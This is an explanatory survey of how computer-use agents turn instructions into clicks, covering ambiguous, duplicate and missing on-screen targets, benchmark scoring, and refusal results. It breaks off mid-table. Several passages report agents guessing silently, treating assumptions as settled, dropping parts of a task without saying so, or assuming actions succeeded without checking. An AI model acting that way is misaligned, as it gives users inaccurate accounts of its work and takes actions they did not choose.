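# Ambiguous on-screen targets and when computer-use agents should ask for clarification

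## How an instruction becomes a click, and how its target can be unclear

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its screen, by clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would. The user gives an instruction in ordinary language, such as "turn on dark mode", and the agent works out the steps and performs them. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes how older, script-based automation handled fixed workflows but needed manual updates whenever a layout changed. An agent built on a language model that can also read images needs no script, but at every click it has to decide which spot on the screen the words refer to. Usually one control fits, but when several do or none does, the agent must guess, look further, stop, or ask the user.

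### The loop and the grounding step

The agent works in a loop. It receives a screenshot, reasons about what to do next, issues an action and receives a new screenshot showing the result. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from the Shanghai company Qiji Zhifeng, describes desktop and web agents that run this same loop. The main difference is that desktop agents work from screenshots, while web agents also receive the page's underlying structure.

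Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, explains that Claude doesn't control the computer directly. Claude returns a request, such as a left click at the point (512, 742), measured in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. The developer's program performs the click and reports back, and the cycle repeats until Claude replies with text and requests no further action. Claude can also request a click, some typing and a new screenshot in one turn, in which case the program types the text wherever the click landed, before Claude sees the result. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking. A misplaced click can therefore go unnoticed for several steps.

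Grounding is the part of the loop that finds the place on the screen that an instruction refers to. *GoClick* (Li, Chen and Zhang, 2026) expresses it as a function, c = g(I, L), where I is the screenshot, L is the referring phrase and c is the coordinates of a point or a rectangle. The phrase may identify a control by its position ("the button at the top right"), its look ("the blue submit button"), its function ("the login field") or a mixture of these. The model trained for grounding in *WinDOM* (Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives each coordinate as a whole number from 0 to 1000, and a program then converts it to pixels. On a screenshot 1280 pixels wide and 720 high, the answer (850, 400) becomes the pixel (1088, 288).

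Some agents use a single model for all of this and others split the work. *BiGrounder* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to plan each step and describe the target, and a separate grounding model (a model trained to find targets) to turn the description into a location. Li and colleagues split the work similarly, with a large planner in the cloud and a very small grounding model on the phone. The split affects where ambiguity gets resolved. If the user says "click Delete" and the planner passes on "the Delete link beside 'bug'", the planner has already chosen among the labels, perhaps without any basis, before the grounding model starts work.

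The standard definition of the grounding task does not allow for an unclear target. For Li Chen and colleagues, an example consists of a screenshot, an instruction and one annotated rectangle, and a click is correct if it lands inside the rectangle. They say they do not assume that the instruction picks out a single element, but when several elements would fit, only the annotated one counts. An output with no readable coordinates counts as a wrong click. A model trained and graded this way has no means of reporting that several elements match or that none does, so grounding errors appear, as they point out, as clicks on unintended controls rather than as refusals.

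### Three labels and three Delete links

Suppose a settings page on a code-hosting site lists three labels, "bug", "question" and "duplicate", each with its own "Delete" link. The user says "click Delete". Every control on the screen that fits the words is a candidate, and the control the user means is the target. The three links are all candidates. They are different-outcome copies because the words fit them equally well but each link removes a different label.

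In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that clicks through web pages and records what each click does. On Gitea, a code-hosting application, it found three labels whose Delete links all opened the same confirmation dialog. The program compared the visible changes after each click and, because they were alike, wrongly merged the three actions into one. An agent that judges a click by the next screenshot could make the same mistake, because the clicks look alike until someone confirms the deletion.

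If only "bug" remained on the page, with one Delete link in its row and another in a menu at the top, both links would delete "bug". These are same-outcome copies, and the user has no reason to care which one the agent clicks. They are common on web pages. For example, a list of code changes links an author's name to the same profile on every line, and a shop links a product's picture and title to the same page.

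Of the 3,586 instructions that Yuan and colleagues generated from Gitea pages, 3,092 matched one element, 193 matched copies with the same outcome, and 301 matched copies with different outcomes. So in roughly one instruction in twelve, the ambiguity could change the outcome. But the figure comes from one application and from a template that names only a control's type and its text ('Click the link "1.25.0"'). It measures how often the text on a control fails to identify it. People may well give clearer instructions, since many would naturally add "the one next to 'bug'".

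Suppose next that the user lacks permission to edit labels, so the page lists all three with no Delete links. "Click Delete" is then a no-match instruction, because no control on the current screen fits it. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for the red button on a screen where every button is blue. It distinguishes this from self-contradictory requests, such as clicking a delete button to save a file, which would make no sense on any screen. The definition of a no-match instruction covers only the current screen, so the missing link may still be further down the page or inside a closed menu.

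In the last variation, the user says "delete the 'bug' label". All three links are present and exactly one fits, so grounding is not difficult. After the agent clicks the link, a dialog gives the option of removing the label from closed issues too or leaving those issues unchanged, and the user hasn't said which to do. The instruction is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the agent needs in order to do what the user wants. Here the gap becomes apparent only after a correct click.

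*AmbiBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks, assumes that an instruction typically covers only part of what the user wants. It separates choices that the software puts on the screen, such as the size of a cola, from preferences that may never appear there, such as having it without ice. An agent may notice the missing size because the menu requires one, but the screen might not prompt it to consider ice. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a similar case outside screen control, in which a request for World Bank data omitted the year. Records existed for several years, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash used 2020 without mentioning that it had made a choice.

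### What "the Delete button" takes for granted

Duplicate and missing controls cause trouble partly because of the word "the". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004) explains Bertrand Russell's view that "the F is G" makes three claims: there is an F, there is at most one F, and whatever is F is G. P. F. Strawson objected that the speaker presupposes that an F exists rather than asserting it, so if there is no F, the sentence is neither true nor false. An agent doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because a command is never true or false. On both accounts, "the Delete button" works as intended when there is exactly one such button and fails when there are none or several.

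Copies of a control that produce the same outcome also break the uniqueness condition, but this causes no problem because the user needs a unique result, and a unique control is just the usual way to get one.

When a user says "click Delete", context has to show which button they mean, and philosophers have struggled to say by what rule it does this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, "the table is covered with books", which no one takes as a claim that only one table exists. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, imagine Anne mentioning "the man you met yesterday" to Pierre. Pierre met many men, but Jacques is the only one he knows Anne knows about, so she must mean Jacques. On the settings page, if the user has just complained about creating "duplicate" by mistake, "click Delete" probably means the button for "duplicate". An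 agent can infer this only if the complaint is in its history.

Real users often rely on context. In *ElderBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on instructions from older adults, 12.85% of the instructions contain references such as "this number" in "Add this number to the blacklist", and 19.28% are indirect, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." Neither type appears in the baseline instructions used for comparison. *ElderBench* classifies the references as ambiguous because the text alone doesn't show what they refer to, but "this number" may be clear to an agent that can see the screen. I would therefore read these percentages as a measure of how much an agent has to take from the screen, not how often it has to ask.

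Context can also help people understand words that are slightly wrong. The philosopher Keith Donnellan observed that someone who points to the man in the dock and calls him "Smith's murderer" can make clear whom they mean even if the man is innocent. Similarly, if a user says "the Delete button" and the page has no such button but does have a link that reads "Remove", most human helpers would know what to click. The no-match category therefore has no sharp boundary.

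When context does not make clear what a phrase refers to, people work it out together. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, describe a speaker offering a noun phrase, which the two parties repair, expand or replace until both accept it, using as little joint effort as they can. A listener might propose a better phrase, such as "you mean the small metal thing shaped like an L?" (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992). Usually, though, the listener accepts the phrase by letting the conversation continue. An agent accepts it by clicking, so the user has no chance to repair the phrase before the agent acts.

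### Clear requests that the model misreads

A model can also miss a target that the request describes clearly. *LookAgain* (2026) gives an example in which the target is the icon-view button in a file dialog, described as looking like four small blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro first marked the list-view button beside it, then checked its answer against the picture and moved left to the correct button. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, marked almost the same spot as Gemini's first attempt and reported success.

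A model can find the right target but select something else, or it can fail to find the target at all. *MHVF* (2026), which searches a screen in successive passes, gives an example of each with the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Asked for "Report Fraud or Scam", the model found the link on its second pass but selected a heading instead. Asked for "Draw rounded corners" in a professional program, it stayed in the wrong pane on both passes and never reached the tool.

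Shi and colleagues ran a test that isolates this kind of error. They took 564 screen elements, had GPT-4o write three new versions of each instruction, and checked by hand that the new versions were unambiguous and meant the same as the original. Qwen3-VL-4B hit 17.4% of the elements under some of the four wordings but not others. For their own model, the figure was 14.8%. Since the models could find these targets under a different wording, the misses are hard to blame on the user.

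Asking the user resolves an unclear request because the user knows which label to remove and the agent does not. Asking often doesn't help when the agent has misread an icon. If the agent asks "which button?", the user can only repeat "the four small blocks", which was already in the request. The wording test suggests that a rephrased answer will sometimes help by luck, but having the agent look again or using a better model addresses the cause more directly.

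In practice, the two problems are hard to separate. If an agent overlooks two of the three Delete links, it sees only one possible target and has no reason to ask. An agent may also ask the user to choose between two controls when only one exists, because it has mistaken a heading for a link.

### What the agent can do next

If an agent is told to "click Delete" and three links could match, it can guess, for instance by clicking the topmost. It can choose from context, using the earlier conversation or the rest of the screen. It can look further by zooming in, scrolling or opening a menu. It can ask which label the user means and wait for the reply. Or it can terminate, ending the task and reporting that it cannot be done as stated.

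An agent can combine these options, and it can guess with or without telling the user. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes agents that ask and wait from agents that ask while carrying on. Of those that carry on without asking, some flag their assumptions, some treat them as established, and others drop the affected part of the task without saying so. Asking while carrying on suits a draft letter, which the user can still change, but if the agent clicks a Delete link while it waits, the answer may come too late.

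What an agent can do also depends on the tools its developer supplies. Anthropic lists 17 screen tools for Claude, including zoom and scroll for inspecting the screen further, but none for asking the user a question. Claude can still ask in plain text, but the sample program in the documentation treats any reply without a tool request as the end of the task, even if the reply is a question such as "which label?"

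## When several controls match the instruction

### One instruction, one annotated box

How an agent treats duplicate controls depends largely on its grounding model, and grounding models learn from examples that have one right answer each. Li Chen and colleagues, whose definition of the task counts only the annotated box even when other elements fit the words, train their model in two stages. First the model copies answers from a teacher model that gets a rough hint of where the box is, and a filter drops every teacher answer that misses the box. Then comes reinforcement learning. The model answers the same instruction eight times, a program scores each answer, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The score is

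r = 0.1 × [1 if the answer has readable coordinates, otherwise 0] + exp(−½[(Δx/σx)² + (Δy/σy)²])

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances from the click to the centre of the annotated box, and σx and σy are half the box's width and height.

If each of the three Delete links on the settings page is 20 pixels high and the next one sits 40 pixels lower, a click on the centre of the annotated link scores 1.1. A click on the centre of the link below it scores 0.1003, practically the same as a click on an empty part of the page. If three of the eight answers hit the annotated link and five hit its neighbours, training reinforces the three and discourages the five, although "click Delete" describes all three links equally well. In the next example the annotated link may be the bottom one, and training would then reinforce clicks on that link and discourage clicks on the one it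 favoured before.

*One Forward Beats Two* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler reward that depends only on whether the click falls inside the box. The model reaches 95.2% on ScreenSpot-v2, a benchmark of 1,272 instructions for phone, desktop and web screenshots. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to difficult instructions, ambiguous links between words and image, and distracting text on the screen. Because each item has only one correct box, the score doesn't distinguish misses caused by an ambiguous instruction from those caused by misreading the screen.

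They also examined the internals of Qwen3-VL-4B, the model they started from. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software, the five screen regions that responded most strongly to the instruction included the target 93.5% of the time, but the final click was right only 53.1% of the time. A region can respond strongly without being a sensible candidate, but the model may still have something like an internal shortlist that is lost when it outputs a single point.

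Benchmark builders usually treat an ambiguous instruction as a defect to fix or remove. ScreenSpot-v2 re-annotated 11.3% of the original ScreenSpot samples to correct wrong boxes and ambiguous wording. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, kept 390 web tasks after a manual review that rejected any with duplicate targets. Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, object that most benchmarks test one "best" instruction per element, and they collected about 17 descriptions for each of 100 desktop elements. They also wanted each description to fit only one element, so they had GPT-4.1 search for other elements that matched. Descriptions based purely on relative position, such as "icon between list and sidebar", often failed that check until the team added visual details.

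This kind of cleaning makes sense for testing whether a model can locate a well-described control. But a high score on a cleaned benchmark gives almost no information about what the model will do when an instruction matches three Delete links.

Ambiguous instructions get into training data unintentionally. *HATS* (Shao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes pipelines in which a program explores an app and records its actions, and a language model then writes an instruction to match. One screen may contain several identical "plus" icons that do different things, and the instruction often omits the context needed to tell them apart. In *HATS*, a model tests the instruction by carrying it out from the same starting screen. If fewer than 70% of the original actions recur, a model adds the missing context and the test runs again.

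An agent trained on the resulting data completed 22.6% of the phone tasks in AndroidWorld, compared with 11.3% for the same base model trained with an earlier method. Clearer instructions account for only part of that gain because the new method also explores apps differently, and the two effects are hard to separate. The replay check is also imperfect, since a lucky guess among the plus icons passes it.

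### Judging a click by what it does

Yuan and colleagues kept the annotated boxes but changed the rule for a correct click. Let o(s, p) be the outcome of clicking point p when the interface is in state s. The target outcome is the most common one among points inside the annotated box, ignoring points where nothing happens. A click is outcome-correct if it produces the target outcome, wherever on the screen it lands. A click inside the box that does nothing no longer counts as correct.

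To apply the definition, their program tests what each click does without letting it do damage. It opens a page in a browser, hovers over a point, records the page, clicks, waits for the page to settle and records it again. It then assigns the outcome to the first category that fits: a move to another page, a new window, a request that would change data on the server, a dialog, a visible change on the page, or no effect. The program blocks page moves and data-changing requests before they go through, so every click starts from the same state.

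It made about 1,000 clicks on each of 94 pages of Gitea, the code-hosting application. Of 4,970 working targets, 17.7% didn't match their box in some way, mostly because a different element did the same thing. For example, clicking either a commit's identifying code or its message opens the commit, and clicking the name of a text field puts the cursor in the field. When the team checked 30 of the mismatches by hand, 28 were real. One of the two mistakes merged the three Delete links, so a few of the copies the program treats as harmless may not be.

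The team then wrote template instructions for the working targets with visible text, at most 40 per page, and gave all 3,586 instructions to three open grounding models. Each pair in the table gives box accuracy, the percentage of clicks inside the annotated box, followed by outcome accuracy, the percentage of clicks that had the same effect as clicking the target.

| What the instruction matches | Items | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | GTA1-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
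|---|---|---|---|---|
| One element | 3,092 | 90.0 / 88.6 | 88.5 / 87.0 | 87.8 / 86.5 |
| Same-outcome copies | 193 | 35.2 / 95.9 | 34.2 / 100 | 28.5 / 90.7 |
| Different-outcome copies | 301 | 32.9 / 32.2 | 35.2 / 33.9 | 29.6 / 28.9 |

For unique elements, outcome accuracy is slightly lower than box accuracy because pages change a little between runs. Even clicking the exact centre of the box reproduced the recorded outcome only 98% of the time.

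When the copies had the same outcome, the models nearly always did what the instruction required, but box scoring marked about two thirds of their clicks as wrong. When the copies had different outcomes, changing the scoring rule did not make any more clicks count as correct. The models clicked the annotated copy about as often in both groups, as one would expect if they choose between copies without regard to what each one does.

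No model could have done well on the different-outcome copies from the words alone. If all three Delete links on a page became items, those items would have the same screenshot and words and differ only in the box. A model that gives the same answer to the same input can get at most one of the three right. All three may not have become items, because the limit of 40 items per page dropped about one in five of the usable targets. The models also had no way to ask for clarification. A reply such as "which label?" would have scored zero, because an answer without readable coordinates counted as wrong under both rules.

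Yuan and colleagues do not report how many copies each item had, so we can't tell whether "about one third" is better or worse than guessing. If most items had three copies, the models performed at chance. If most had two, they did worse than chance, and if most had six, they did much better, perhaps because the annotated copies were often where the models tend to click.

The different-outcome copies make up 8.4% of the items but, by the figures in the table, account for between 33% and 36% of the three models' errors under outcome scoring. If the models had known which copy the user meant and clicked it as reliably as they click unique elements, overall accuracy would have risen by 4.5 to 4.8 points. Crediting same-outcome copies raised it by about two points. So on these pages, missing information about the target lowered the models' scores more than unfair scoring did, at least for instructions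 that consist only of a control's type and text.

### An online shop, a public benchmark and a different reward

The same team repeated the test on Oscar, an open-source online shop, where 31.2% of 1,224 working targets did not match their box. On the 55 items with copies that led to the same outcome, box accuracy was 47–49% and outcome accuracy was 96–100%. About one in three clicks that box scoring marked wrong had the right outcome, compared with about one in five on Gitea.

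ScreenSpot-v2 consists of still images, so a program can't click on them to see what happens. Yuan and colleagues judged 360 rejected clicks from 11 models by eye, without knowing which model had made each one, and two independent reviewers rechecked 60 of them. The team found that 6.4% of the clicks would have done the right thing. The share was 14.4% on web screenshots but about 1% on phone and desktop screenshots, because a control in a native app usually has only one place to click.

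The share was highest for the strongest models, at 20.6% for clicks from the three in the table. But only 22 of the 360 clicks were equivalent in all, and the interval around the 20.6% runs from 12.7% to 31.6%. Correcting for such clicks raises a model's score by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Across 58 published comparisons, the median gap between a new model and the best earlier one of its size was 1.15 points, so the ranking of two close models can depend on which of two equivalent links each one clicks.

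The audit also found five items with probable labelling errors that remained after the earlier repair. In one, the instruction is to switch the temperature display to Fahrenheit, but the annotated box is on "Notifications". In two others, the instruction fits both the annotated box and the place the model clicked.

Even if box scoring is unfair to elements that produce the same outcome, training with box rewards worked about as well as training with a broader reward in an experiment by Yuan and colleagues. They trained two versions of a three-billion-parameter model on 1,589 Gitea items, of which 313 had at least one equivalent element. They rewarded one version only inside the annotated box and the other on any equivalent element as well. Over three training runs of each, outcome accuracy on unfamiliar page layouts averaged 85.2% with the box reward and 85.0% with the broader one.

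The broader reward could add little because the untrained model already reached the right outcome 92% of the time on held-out items with same-outcome copies. Every trained version reached the right outcome on all of these items, but chose the annotated copy in only 27–29% of cases. The effects of the arbitrary labels seem to have cancelled out. A larger model or longer training might give a different result.

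Neither reward solves the problem of matching controls that lead to different outcomes. Both give a positive score for choosing one of the three Delete links and zero for the other two, so a model that guesses still scores higher on average than one that gives no coordinates.

### Choosing by context

An agent doesn't need to ask which of the three Delete links the user means when context makes it clear, as the complaint about "duplicate" did, provided the agent has the history and reads it correctly.

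*RealWebAssist* (Ye, Shi and colleagues) contains instructions that depend on this kind of context. Ten people at a US university each spent 40 minutes telling an experimenter what to do on real websites, with open-ended goals such as buying an outfit for a formal event. One participant asked for the cheapest product, then its reviews, and then said "Go back and select the one to the right". The last request only makes sense to someone who remembers which product was the cheapest. The benchmark has 1,885 instructions from 66 websites, and where several clicks would satisfy the user, it accepts a click in any of several marked boxes.

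GTA-1, the best grounding model in the test by this measure, made the right click on 61.5% of steps when it worked directly from the user's words. The team then added a reasoning model, which used the current screenshot and a written summary of the last ten steps to turn the user's words into an explicit instruction for GTA-1. With OpenAI's o3 as the reasoning model, step accuracy rose to 76.7%, and the share of tasks with every instruction carried out correctly rose from 3.7% to 14.0%. Training GTA-1 on instructions from real users helped much less. It raised step accuracy to 64.3% without o3 and added nothing when o3 rewrote the instructions.

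Some of that gain came from requests that need no history, such as "click the first one". GTA-1 also failed on these, and o3 helped by replacing "the first one" with the title of the tab. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of remembering earlier steps from the benefit of understanding language better.

Human operators got 99.2% of steps right. The answer key is based on the operators' own clicks, with mistakes corrected, so this figure somewhat overstates their accuracy. Even so, it indicates that the instructions were rarely ambiguous to a person who had followed the whole session. Most of the errors that o3 and GTA-1 made, on 23.3% of steps, were therefore failures to use the available context or to click accurately. An agent that asked the user about all of these steps would have asked many unnecessary questions.

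Ye and colleagues also found that in 56.7% of the errors, o3's rewritten instruction referred to the wrong element. In the other 43.3%, the instruction was right but GTA-1 missed the element. In one case, the user had opened the first two search results in new tabs and then said "look at the first one we just opened". o3 pointed to the first search result instead of the first new tab. Either could be "the first one", and only the words "we just opened" rule out the search result.

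The models in that test date from 2025, but the difficulty persists in newer ones. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested models including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra on requests from people wearing a camera, such as adding "the tortillas I'm using" to a shopping cart. The models succeeded on 86.1% of tasks on average when the instruction described the target explicitly. The average fell to 64.2% when they had to work out the target from recorded video, with the same websites and goals, and was 63.4% with live video and changing requests.

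Some of that drop must come from recognising a half-hidden package in a video, which is visually harder than reading a web page. Models also differed widely, with Terra completing 87.0% of the live tasks and Kimi K2.6 only 39.0%, so "use the context" is much safer advice for some agents than for others.

### Rewriting an instruction without the history

Some agents rewrite the instruction using much less context. *MEGA-GUI* (Kwak, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) first zooms in on the part of the screen where the target probably is. GPT-4o then identifies the application from the cropped image and writes a more explicit instruction for the grounding model. In the design program Figma, it turns "Share this" into a request to click the main "Share" button, the blue one in the top-right toolbar. GPT-4o isn't given the rest of the screen or any earlier conversation.

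Adding this step to a system that already zoomed in and enlarged the image raised accuracy by 5.19 points on ScreenSpot-Pro and by 9.61 points on OSWorld-G, a benchmark of everyday desktop software with vaguer instructions. On the easier ScreenSpot-v2, the gain was 3.35 points.

These gains need careful interpretation because instructions can be vague in several ways. "Share this" doesn't say what the control looks like, but someone who knows Figma can fill that in. Knowing the software doesn't help with "Click Delete" when Delete appears beside three labels, because the instruction doesn't specify which one the user wants.

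In a smaller experiment, Kwak and colleagues compared several prompts for the rewriting model on 100 ScreenSpot-Pro items. Asking the model only to be specific and unambiguous raised accuracy by 3 points on the original images and did not change it on enlarged ones. Requiring a fixed format, with a clarified instruction and a detailed description of the element, raised accuracy by 6 points on the original images and 1 point on the enlarged ones. Each point is one item, so the differences between prompts are weak evidence. But the benefit shrank when the image was easier to see, which fits the idea that rewriting mostly helped the grounding model see the control.

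Rewriting an instruction can also cause errors. A grounding model that has learned to associate the floppy-disk icon with saving may handle "Save the document" correctly. If the rewriting model changes this to "Click the button labeled 'Save' next to the file name" and the icon has no label, the grounding model searches for text that isn't there. Kwak and colleagues list this among the typical failures of their system.

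### How context and position mislead

Background knowledge can also lead a model to add a purpose the user never expressed. In one failure that Wang and colleagues describe, the instruction was to click the button above "May 17th 2023". In its written reasoning, the model picked out a grey heart-shaped button and explained that clicking it would save the activity to the user's favourites. The instruction didn't mention favourites. The model inferred that purpose from what heart icons often do.

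A model can also misidentify controls and find several matches when there is only one. When one model was told to type into a search box, its reasoning listed two at the top of the page, and it chose the one on the left, which was actually a light-coloured button with faint text. Asking the user which search box to use would have puzzled them, because there was only one.

An instruction can also match the text of a control's label. A model told to click the "First Name" textbox clicked the words "First Name" above it. Wang and colleagues count this as an error and take it as a sign that the model matches words without checking what kind of control they belong to. Under Yuan and colleagues' outcome rule, whether the click is correct depends on the page's code. If the code ties the label to the field, clicking the label puts the cursor in the field, as the user wanted. If it doesn't, the click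 does nothing, and any text the agent types next won't go into the field. A screenshot usually doesn't show whether the label is tied to the field.

People tend to distinguish between duplicate controls by position, as in "the Delete link next to 'bug'". In the same study, Wang and colleagues gave three models two versions of each instruction with the same screenshot. One version named the target ("Click on 'Submit' button"), and the other located it relative to a neighbour ("Click on the button above 'Email'").

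| Model | Target named | Target located by a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% |

So a user who specifies the right copy of a control may still get the wrong one. Rewriting the instruction explicitly has the same problem, because "the Delete link beside 'bug'" also describes the target by position, and a separate grounding model has to interpret it.

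Some of the drop may be due to the instructions rather than the models. The manual review in *GUI-Perturbed* checked that the element's text and type matched and that there were no duplicate targets. Those checks suit instructions that name the target, but "the button above 'Email'" could still fit two buttons. Jandial and colleagues found that descriptions by relative position often fit more than one element. But this is unlikely to explain a fall from 91% to 35%, and in one of the published errors the model confused left and right.

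All three models are derived from the same base model. Newer models do better, but they still get fewer spatial instructions right than basic ones. On the desktop benchmark UI-Vision, the 2026 model that Liu and colleagues trained got 49.2% of the basic instructions right and 25.4% of the spatial ones. The best earlier model of similar size got 18.4% of the spatial ones right.

Letting a model reason in writing before it clicks is not a reliable fix. For UI-TARS-1.5, it narrowed the gap between targets identified by name and those identified by position from 63.3 points to 48.7. But it made GTA1 worse under every condition, including instructions by position, where it helped the other two models. In one failure, the model was told to click a Verizon image, wrote that the image was "located at the bottom of the product details section", and then clicked an unrelated image at the bottom of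 the screen.

### A resolved ambiguity or a hidden guess

A rewritten instruction looks as if it has settled the question of which control the user meant. Whether it really has depends on what the rewriting model had to work with. Let T be the control the user means, I the screenshot, L the user's words and H the history available to the agent. However clever the rewriting, the chance of a correct click cannot exceed

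max over t of P(T = t | I, L, H),

which is the probability of the most likely target given everything the agent has. If the user says "click Delete" with no history and each label is equally likely, the ceiling is one third. GPT-4o can turn the request into "click the Delete link beside 'bug'", and the grounding model can then hit that link every time, but the agent will still delete the wrong label in two cases out of three.

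If the user has just complained about creating the label "duplicate" by mistake, there might be an 80% chance that they mean that label, so a good rewrite of the instruction names it. Using the history makes the instruction more likely to be right, but the choice of label is still a guess, and the rewritten instruction reads the same whether that guess is right or wrong.

Suppose three users have the same screen, words and history, but each has a different label in mind. The rewriting model gets the same input in all three cases, so if it always writes "beside 'bug'", it is right for only one user. Varying its answer at random does no better on average.

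Measured against this ceiling, the gains in *MEGA-GUI* and *RealWebAssist* show that rewriting resolves some of the ambiguity. GPT-4o and o3 had no access to the annotated boxes, and average accuracy would not have risen by 5 or 15 points if they had only guessed in place of the grounding model. In many items, then, the screen, the history or general knowledge of software was enough to identify one control, but the grounding model had failed to identify it by itself.

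But the same figures can't be applied to items where the available information left several controls equally likely, because neither benchmark reports those items separately. A direct test would be to have a model rewrite the 301 Gitea instructions that have different-outcome copies, without telling it the target, and measure whether outcome accuracy changes. By the argument above, it shouldn't change unless the annotated copies follow a pattern the model can pick up.

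In the nearest existing experiment, Yuan and colleagues had a small language model rewrite all 3,586 instructions as natural tasks. For example, 'Click the link "1.25.0"' became "Go to the admin configuration page". An important difference is that this model received the target's text, type and effect, the kind of information that only the user ordinarily has, although it didn't see the screen. Even with that advantage, box accuracy on the two sites fell by 10 to 16 points, because a description of a purpose is harder to match to a control than the control's own text. The team gives no separate result for different-outcome copies.

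Hidden guesses are also hard to catch later, because the grounding model may receive only the rewritten instruction, which matches one control exactly. In more than half of the errors that Ye and colleagues analysed, o3 gave GTA-1 an explicit instruction for the wrong element, and GTA-1 could not detect the mistake. The agent therefore has to decide before rewriting the instruction whether to ask the user, or the rewriting model has to pass on that it made a choice.

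A model that rewrites instructions could return all three Delete links and note that the words fit each of them. But the prompts that Kwak and colleagues published don't allow that answer. In them, they ask for the "most relevant" element or for a description of the target, and in one they explicitly forbid vague wording. Their system has a separate check for instructions that cannot be carried out, and they suggest that it could eventually ask the user about overly ambiguous requests. The version they tested only gives a yes or no on whether the screen has a suitable place to click, so three Delete links would get a yes.

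## When no control matches the instruction

### Why a model clicks anyway

On the version of the settings page without Delete links, a grounding model that can only output coordinates must still pick a point when told to "click Delete". It picks whatever looks closest, perhaps the label "duplicate". The usual rewards do little to encourage any other response, because they depend on hitting an annotated box, and an instruction with no matching control has no such box.

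Such instructions are also rare in training data. *GroundGUI* (2026) compares earlier grounding datasets and points out that a program that derives every instruction from an element in the screenshot cannot produce one without a target. Of those datasets, only JEDI contains absent targets. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) has a language model write tasks for agents and tells it to name only visible elements. If a task would need something hidden or missing, the model must choose the closest achievable reading, so the tasks never require an agent to report that something is missing.

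Tests of whole agents have a similar bias. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), which studies agents that call software tools, argues that most tests reward persistence and completion and seldom check whether an agent stops when a task has become impossible.

The simplest remedy is to give the model an explicit way to report that the element is absent. Ant Group's *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to return [-1, -1], an off-screen point, in this case. *LookAgain* gives its model a "confirm" tool with a "failed" status and a text field for the reason. The text field matters if another model has to choose the next action, because [-1, -1] doesn't show whether the whole control is missing or only its colour is wrong.

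Once a refusal can earn a reward, guessing is no longer always the best policy. Let a be the probability that the target is absent, and q the chance of clicking correctly if it is present. If a correct click and a correct refusal earn one point each, refusing scores better on average when

a > (1 − a)q.

For a model that hits 90% of the targets that are present, the break-even point is a = 0.47. Without a "not here" output, the comparison always favors the right-hand side, however certain the model is that the target is missing.

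A model that can refuse may also refuse when the target is present. The Venus Team reports that refusal training may slightly lower scores on benchmarks where every target is present. Developers can limit this error through the prompt. The *T2T Technical Report* (2026), which covers turning video tutorials into training examples for agents, describes a first prompt that asks for a best guess whenever a plausible match exists. A second, more cautious pass explicitly allows the model to answer that the target is absent.

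### Absent, hidden and misdescribed targets

If the Delete link doesn't exist for this user, the agent should report the problem. If the link exists but is out of sight, the agent should keep looking. The link may also be in plain view but wrongly described, as when the user asks for "the red Delete link" and the link is grey. In that case, the agent should click the grey link or check with the user.

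A single screenshot often doesn't show whether a target is absent or just hidden. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng et al., 2025) gives the example "Click to open the Firefox browser" on a screen with no Firefox icon. The browser may not be installed, or it may be in the applications menu. In either case, a grounding model should report that the icon is not on the screen, but an agent would be wrong to end the task if the browser is in the menu.

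They also note that a faulty instruction may come from an automated planner rather than a person. If the planner invented the Firefox step, asking the user about it would only confuse them, so the "not here" answer should go back to the planner first.

### What the refusal tests found

Xie and colleagues built OSWorld-G, a benchmark of 564 desktop instructions, 54 of which cannot be carried out on the screen shown. Of the 13 models they tested, eight never refused correctly, including OpenAI's Operator. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, correctly refusing 21 of the 54 (38.9%). The overall score hardly reflects this skill, because these instructions make up only 9.6% of the benchmark. UI-TARS-72B scored 57.1% overall without a single correct refusal, while Gemini scored 45.2%.

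The same team trained the JEDI models on more than 2.6 million refusal examples, which they made by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots. The models still refused only 7.4% of the infeasible items. One possible reason is that the training examples were too easy. An instruction about a spreadsheet clearly doesn't match a screenshot of a music player, whereas the test screenshots come from agents performing tasks, and the missing control is often one that could plausibly be there.

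Scoring programs can also miss refusals. *AdaGround* (2026) reports that on 12 of the 54 items, Qwen3-VL-32B wrote in plain text that the element was not on the screen. The scoring program counted all 12 as wrong because the model had not used the required format.

Kwak and colleagues built a separate yes-or-no check in which Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether an instruction is feasible before the grounding step, when their system looks for a target. They ran it on the 54 infeasible items and on the other 510, where any refusal is a false alarm.

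| Prompt and image | Infeasible items refused (of 54) | Feasible items refused (of 510) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no only | 68.5% | 6.3% |
| Reasons first | 72.2% | 9.9% |
| Reasons first, image enlarged 2× | 78.0% | 5.3% |
| Reasons first, image enlarged 3× | 74.1% | 6.9% |
| Reasons first, with extra rules | 68.5% | 3.3% |

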